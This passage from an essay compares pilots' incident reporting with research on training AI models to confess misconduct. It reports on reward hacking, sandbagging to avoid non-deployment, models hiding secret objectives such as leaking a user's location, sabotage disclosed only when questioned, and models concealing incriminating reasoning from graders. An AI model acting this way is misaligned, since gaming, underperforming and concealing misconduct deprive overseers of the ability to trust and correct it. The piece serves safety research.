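This bargain makes sense only if the company fixes the problem. The rules could therefore let a company keep its protection only if it shows within 90 days that it has removed the cause. If it missed that deadline, the office would tell the regulator.

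## When the AI system is the one reporting

In the example of the test left online, the engineer learned about the agent's requests from a log the next morning. The agent could have reported them itself if its developer had trained it to. Developers have begun to try such training, and they face much the same problem the FAA had with pilots. If training penalises a model for admitting misconduct, the model may learn to continue the misconduct without admitting it.

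OpenAI has found that when training penalises a model for revealing misconduct in its written reasoning, the model can learn to leave out the incriminating thoughts and still misbehave.

These penalties come from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader, often another model, scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can score well by doing the task or by exploiting a weakness in the grader. Researchers call the latter reward hacking.

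### A confession after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for admitting what it did wrong. OpenAI tried it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking in four steps.

1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer as usual for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, including implicit ones, assesses whether it followed each, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
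3. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty.
4. Training applies this score to the confession alone. Admitting to a hack can neither lower nor raise the score for the answer.

In aviation terms, this is a use restriction without a waiver. The first grader can still mark down a bad answer if it detects the fault, but it cannot use the confession to find it. In the earlier model of the decision to report, confessing therefore doesn't raise the risk of a penalty, and the honesty score adds a benefit that pilots don't get.

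The model also keeps whatever it gained by misbehaving. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by researchers who worked on the method, compares it to an anonymous tip line where culprits can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep the proceeds. This could encourage the model to misbehave so that it has something to confess, but the fourth step should prevent that, because a good confession does not reinforce the answer that came before it.

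### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the model on tasks that were unlike those in its confession training and were designed to provoke scheming, reward hacking, broken instructions and made-up facts. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of runs.

That figure is a share of all runs, so the share of violations the model failed to admit depends on how often it misbehaved. It failed to admit about 9 percent of its violations if it misbehaved in half the runs, and 44 percent if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI says that the model was very likely to confess when it misbehaved, and that most of its failures to confess came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes it had not recognised.

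Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even before it the model rarely accused itself falsely. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure.

Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it did so to stay under the limit. Those confessions leave out the reason, which is what aviation investigators most want from a pilot's report.

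The tests were good at provoking misconduct in the model's answers, but they also leave open how honest the model would be if it had a reason to lie about that misconduct afterwards. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data for training, and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

### Why a model might find honesty easier

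A model that can fool the grader of its answers might also fool the grader of its confessions, but Barak and colleagues argue that it usually has less incentive to. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing and a hack has a 50 percent chance, so hacking earns more reward on average. Suppose also that a false denial would fool the confession grader half the time. The model can instead confess and point to the line of code where it cheated, which is easy for the grader to check. If the grader accepts that confession more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than denying.

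OpenAI tested this by using the same weak grader for both answers and confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of these failures, but the model confessed to more of them, eventually close to 100 percent.

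This is encouraging, because nobody had to give the grader the right answers. It is also an easy case, since anyone can check a word count once they know to look. A more capable model might write false denials that the grader accepts 95 percent of the time. If the grader accepted only 90 percent of honest confessions, lying would be rewarded more often than confessing. The grader can't reject every denial, because a model that has done nothing wrong must be able to report that. The argument therefore depends on graders still being able to detect false denials as models become more capable.

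### Confessing under orders to keep quiet

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a direct reason to lie by instructing it to pursue a hidden objective while doing an ordinary job, and to keep the objective confidential. In one task it had to book flights for conference visitors but use only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. In another it had to plan a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside email address. When the researchers asked the untrained model whether it had a hidden objective, it always said no.

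They then trained a copy on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model answered wrongly in half of them, and in all of them it truthfully said, when asked, whether its answer had been right. None of the conversations mentioned hidden objectives. Afterwards the model admitted to its hidden objectives almost every time, and it falsely claimed to have one in at most 1 percent of cases. When questioned further, it revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task. It could still carry out the objectives about as well as before.

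This goes further than OpenAI's tests, but the secret was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat it to answer honestly. Li and colleagues warn that a model might acquire an objective during training and be unable to put it into words. The training also made the model less obedient in general. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, it followed the developer 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. Some of its apparent honesty may therefore have come from being less inclined to obey the order to keep quiet, though Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause.

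Both methods rely on someone asking, and an AI system may not report its misconduct otherwise. In a 2026 test, according to Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed its sabotage of an experiment only after direct questions. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, instead trained agents to send a signal while they were misbehaving. This greatly reduced the share of covert attacks that succeeded undetected, including in settings unlike those used in training. It also worked when nobody had instructed the agents to misbehave.

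The agents reported less often when their instructions presented the misconduct as legitimate. This resembles what Marx calls at-risk behaviour, in which people think a shortcut is justified and so see nothing to report. An outside monitor missed many attacks that the agents reported and caught others that they did not report, so the two worked best together, much as radar and pilots' reports do.

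### Keeping written reasoning away from graders

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can check it for signs of misconduct, but this is reliable only while the model has no incentive to disguise it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders should penalise attempts to hack a test environment but should not see the model's chain of thought.

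Like confessions, this separates a source of information from punishment.

| Source of information | Who cannot use it to penalise | Can other evidence still bring a penalty? | Is there a reward for candour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's report to NASA | The FAA | Yes, unless the waiver applies | No, though the waiver may spare the pilot a penalty |
| Model's confession | The grader of the answer | Yes | Yes, a score for honesty |
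| Model's written reasoning | Automated graders | Yes | No |

A confession covers only the instructions that the model lists, so it may omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about, whereas the model's written reasoning might reveal it by accident. But future models may reason in ways that people cannot read, and OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitor confessions, it often did worse than a monitor given the reasoning, although it did better on some tests. Many of those tests checked whether a hint had influenced the model, which isn't what confessions are for.

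Developers have sometimes exposed the reasoning to graders by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that it had broken its own policy during part of the training of recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises a similar lapse, in which a technical error exposed about 8 percent of the reasoning to graders. The error affected three of Anthropic's models and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had already affected one of the three.

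If NASA leaked one pilot's name and nobody found out, other pilots would go on reporting as before. But if a model's reports leak to the graders that score it in training, the scores change the model directly, even if it never detects the leak. Developers therefore need to check what their graders can see, not just rely on a written policy.

### How a model differs from a pilot

A pilot deciding whether to report a mistake weighs a known penalty, and the FAA can influence her decision by promising leniency. A developer's promise to a model matters much less than the scores the developer gives it during training, because those scores change the model itself. Once the model is in use, it may receive no scores at all. Whether it reports its mistakes then depends on whether the habit carries over to situations it didn't meet in training, which a promise can't ensure.

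A model may also not know what it did wrong, just as some hospital staff don't recognise an incident when they see one. Li and colleagues found that a model's own beliefs matter more than the facts when training it to be honest. They trained a model on hard questions that it consistently got wrong. Teaching it to call its answers false, against its own belief, removed most of the improvement in honesty about hidden objectives. Much of the improvement returned when they taught it to report its mistaken beliefs instead. A model trained to report what it believes could sincerely say that it had followed every instruction and be wrong.

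In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) cast doubt on how much models know about themselves. They asked models to predict how often they would misbehave, for example by misusing a tool or giving in to pressure, then measured what the models did. The correlation between the two was only 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking them about capable AI agents in general predicted their own behaviour slightly better, at 0.28. The models seemed to be describing AI systems in general even when asked about themselves.

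Predicting one's behaviour is harder than reviewing a finished answer, so this result doesn't show that confessions are unreliable. But it does raise the question of whether a confessing model has any information about its answer that a careful reader of the transcript wouldn't have. Barak and colleagues think it may, because while confessing it can draw on the internal computations behind its answer, including those it never wrote down. They haven't yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's. If it doesn't, a separate reviewer could do the same job without having its own record to defend.

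Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at some narrow predictions, but the training changed the behaviour they were predicting, whereas asking a pilot to fill in a form seldom changes how she flies.

### What happens if developers train away what models confess

Developers want confessions so that they can fix what is wrong, but some fixes could penalise honesty again. If a developer lowers the score of every answer that a model admits to faking, it has removed the protection for confessing. Repairing the faulty task or grader is safer because, like the FAA correcting a chart after a pilot's report, it brings no penalty for the individual confession.

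Fixing the faults that a model confesses to could gradually favour concealment, even if nobody punishes a confession. Suppose a model has 100 ways of cheating and confesses to 90 of them. After the developer fixes those 90, only the ten that the model never confesses to still earn high scores, and further training reinforces them. The confession rate would have fallen from 90 percent to zero.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the follow-up by Barak and colleagues reports an experiment on whether the way researchers use a model's confessions changes how much it confesses. Li and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did not test this either, though another group may have. An experiment could start with three copies of a model that confesses reliably. Researchers would ignore the first copy's confessions, repair the faults the second confessed to, and penalise the third for each fault it admitted.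 To measure what share of its violations each copy admitted, they would need violations they could detect without the confessions, such as wrong word counts.

Experience with written reasoning suggests that the third copy would learn to confess less. The second copy is harder to predict and matters more in practice, because a responsible developer would not ignore the faults its models confess.
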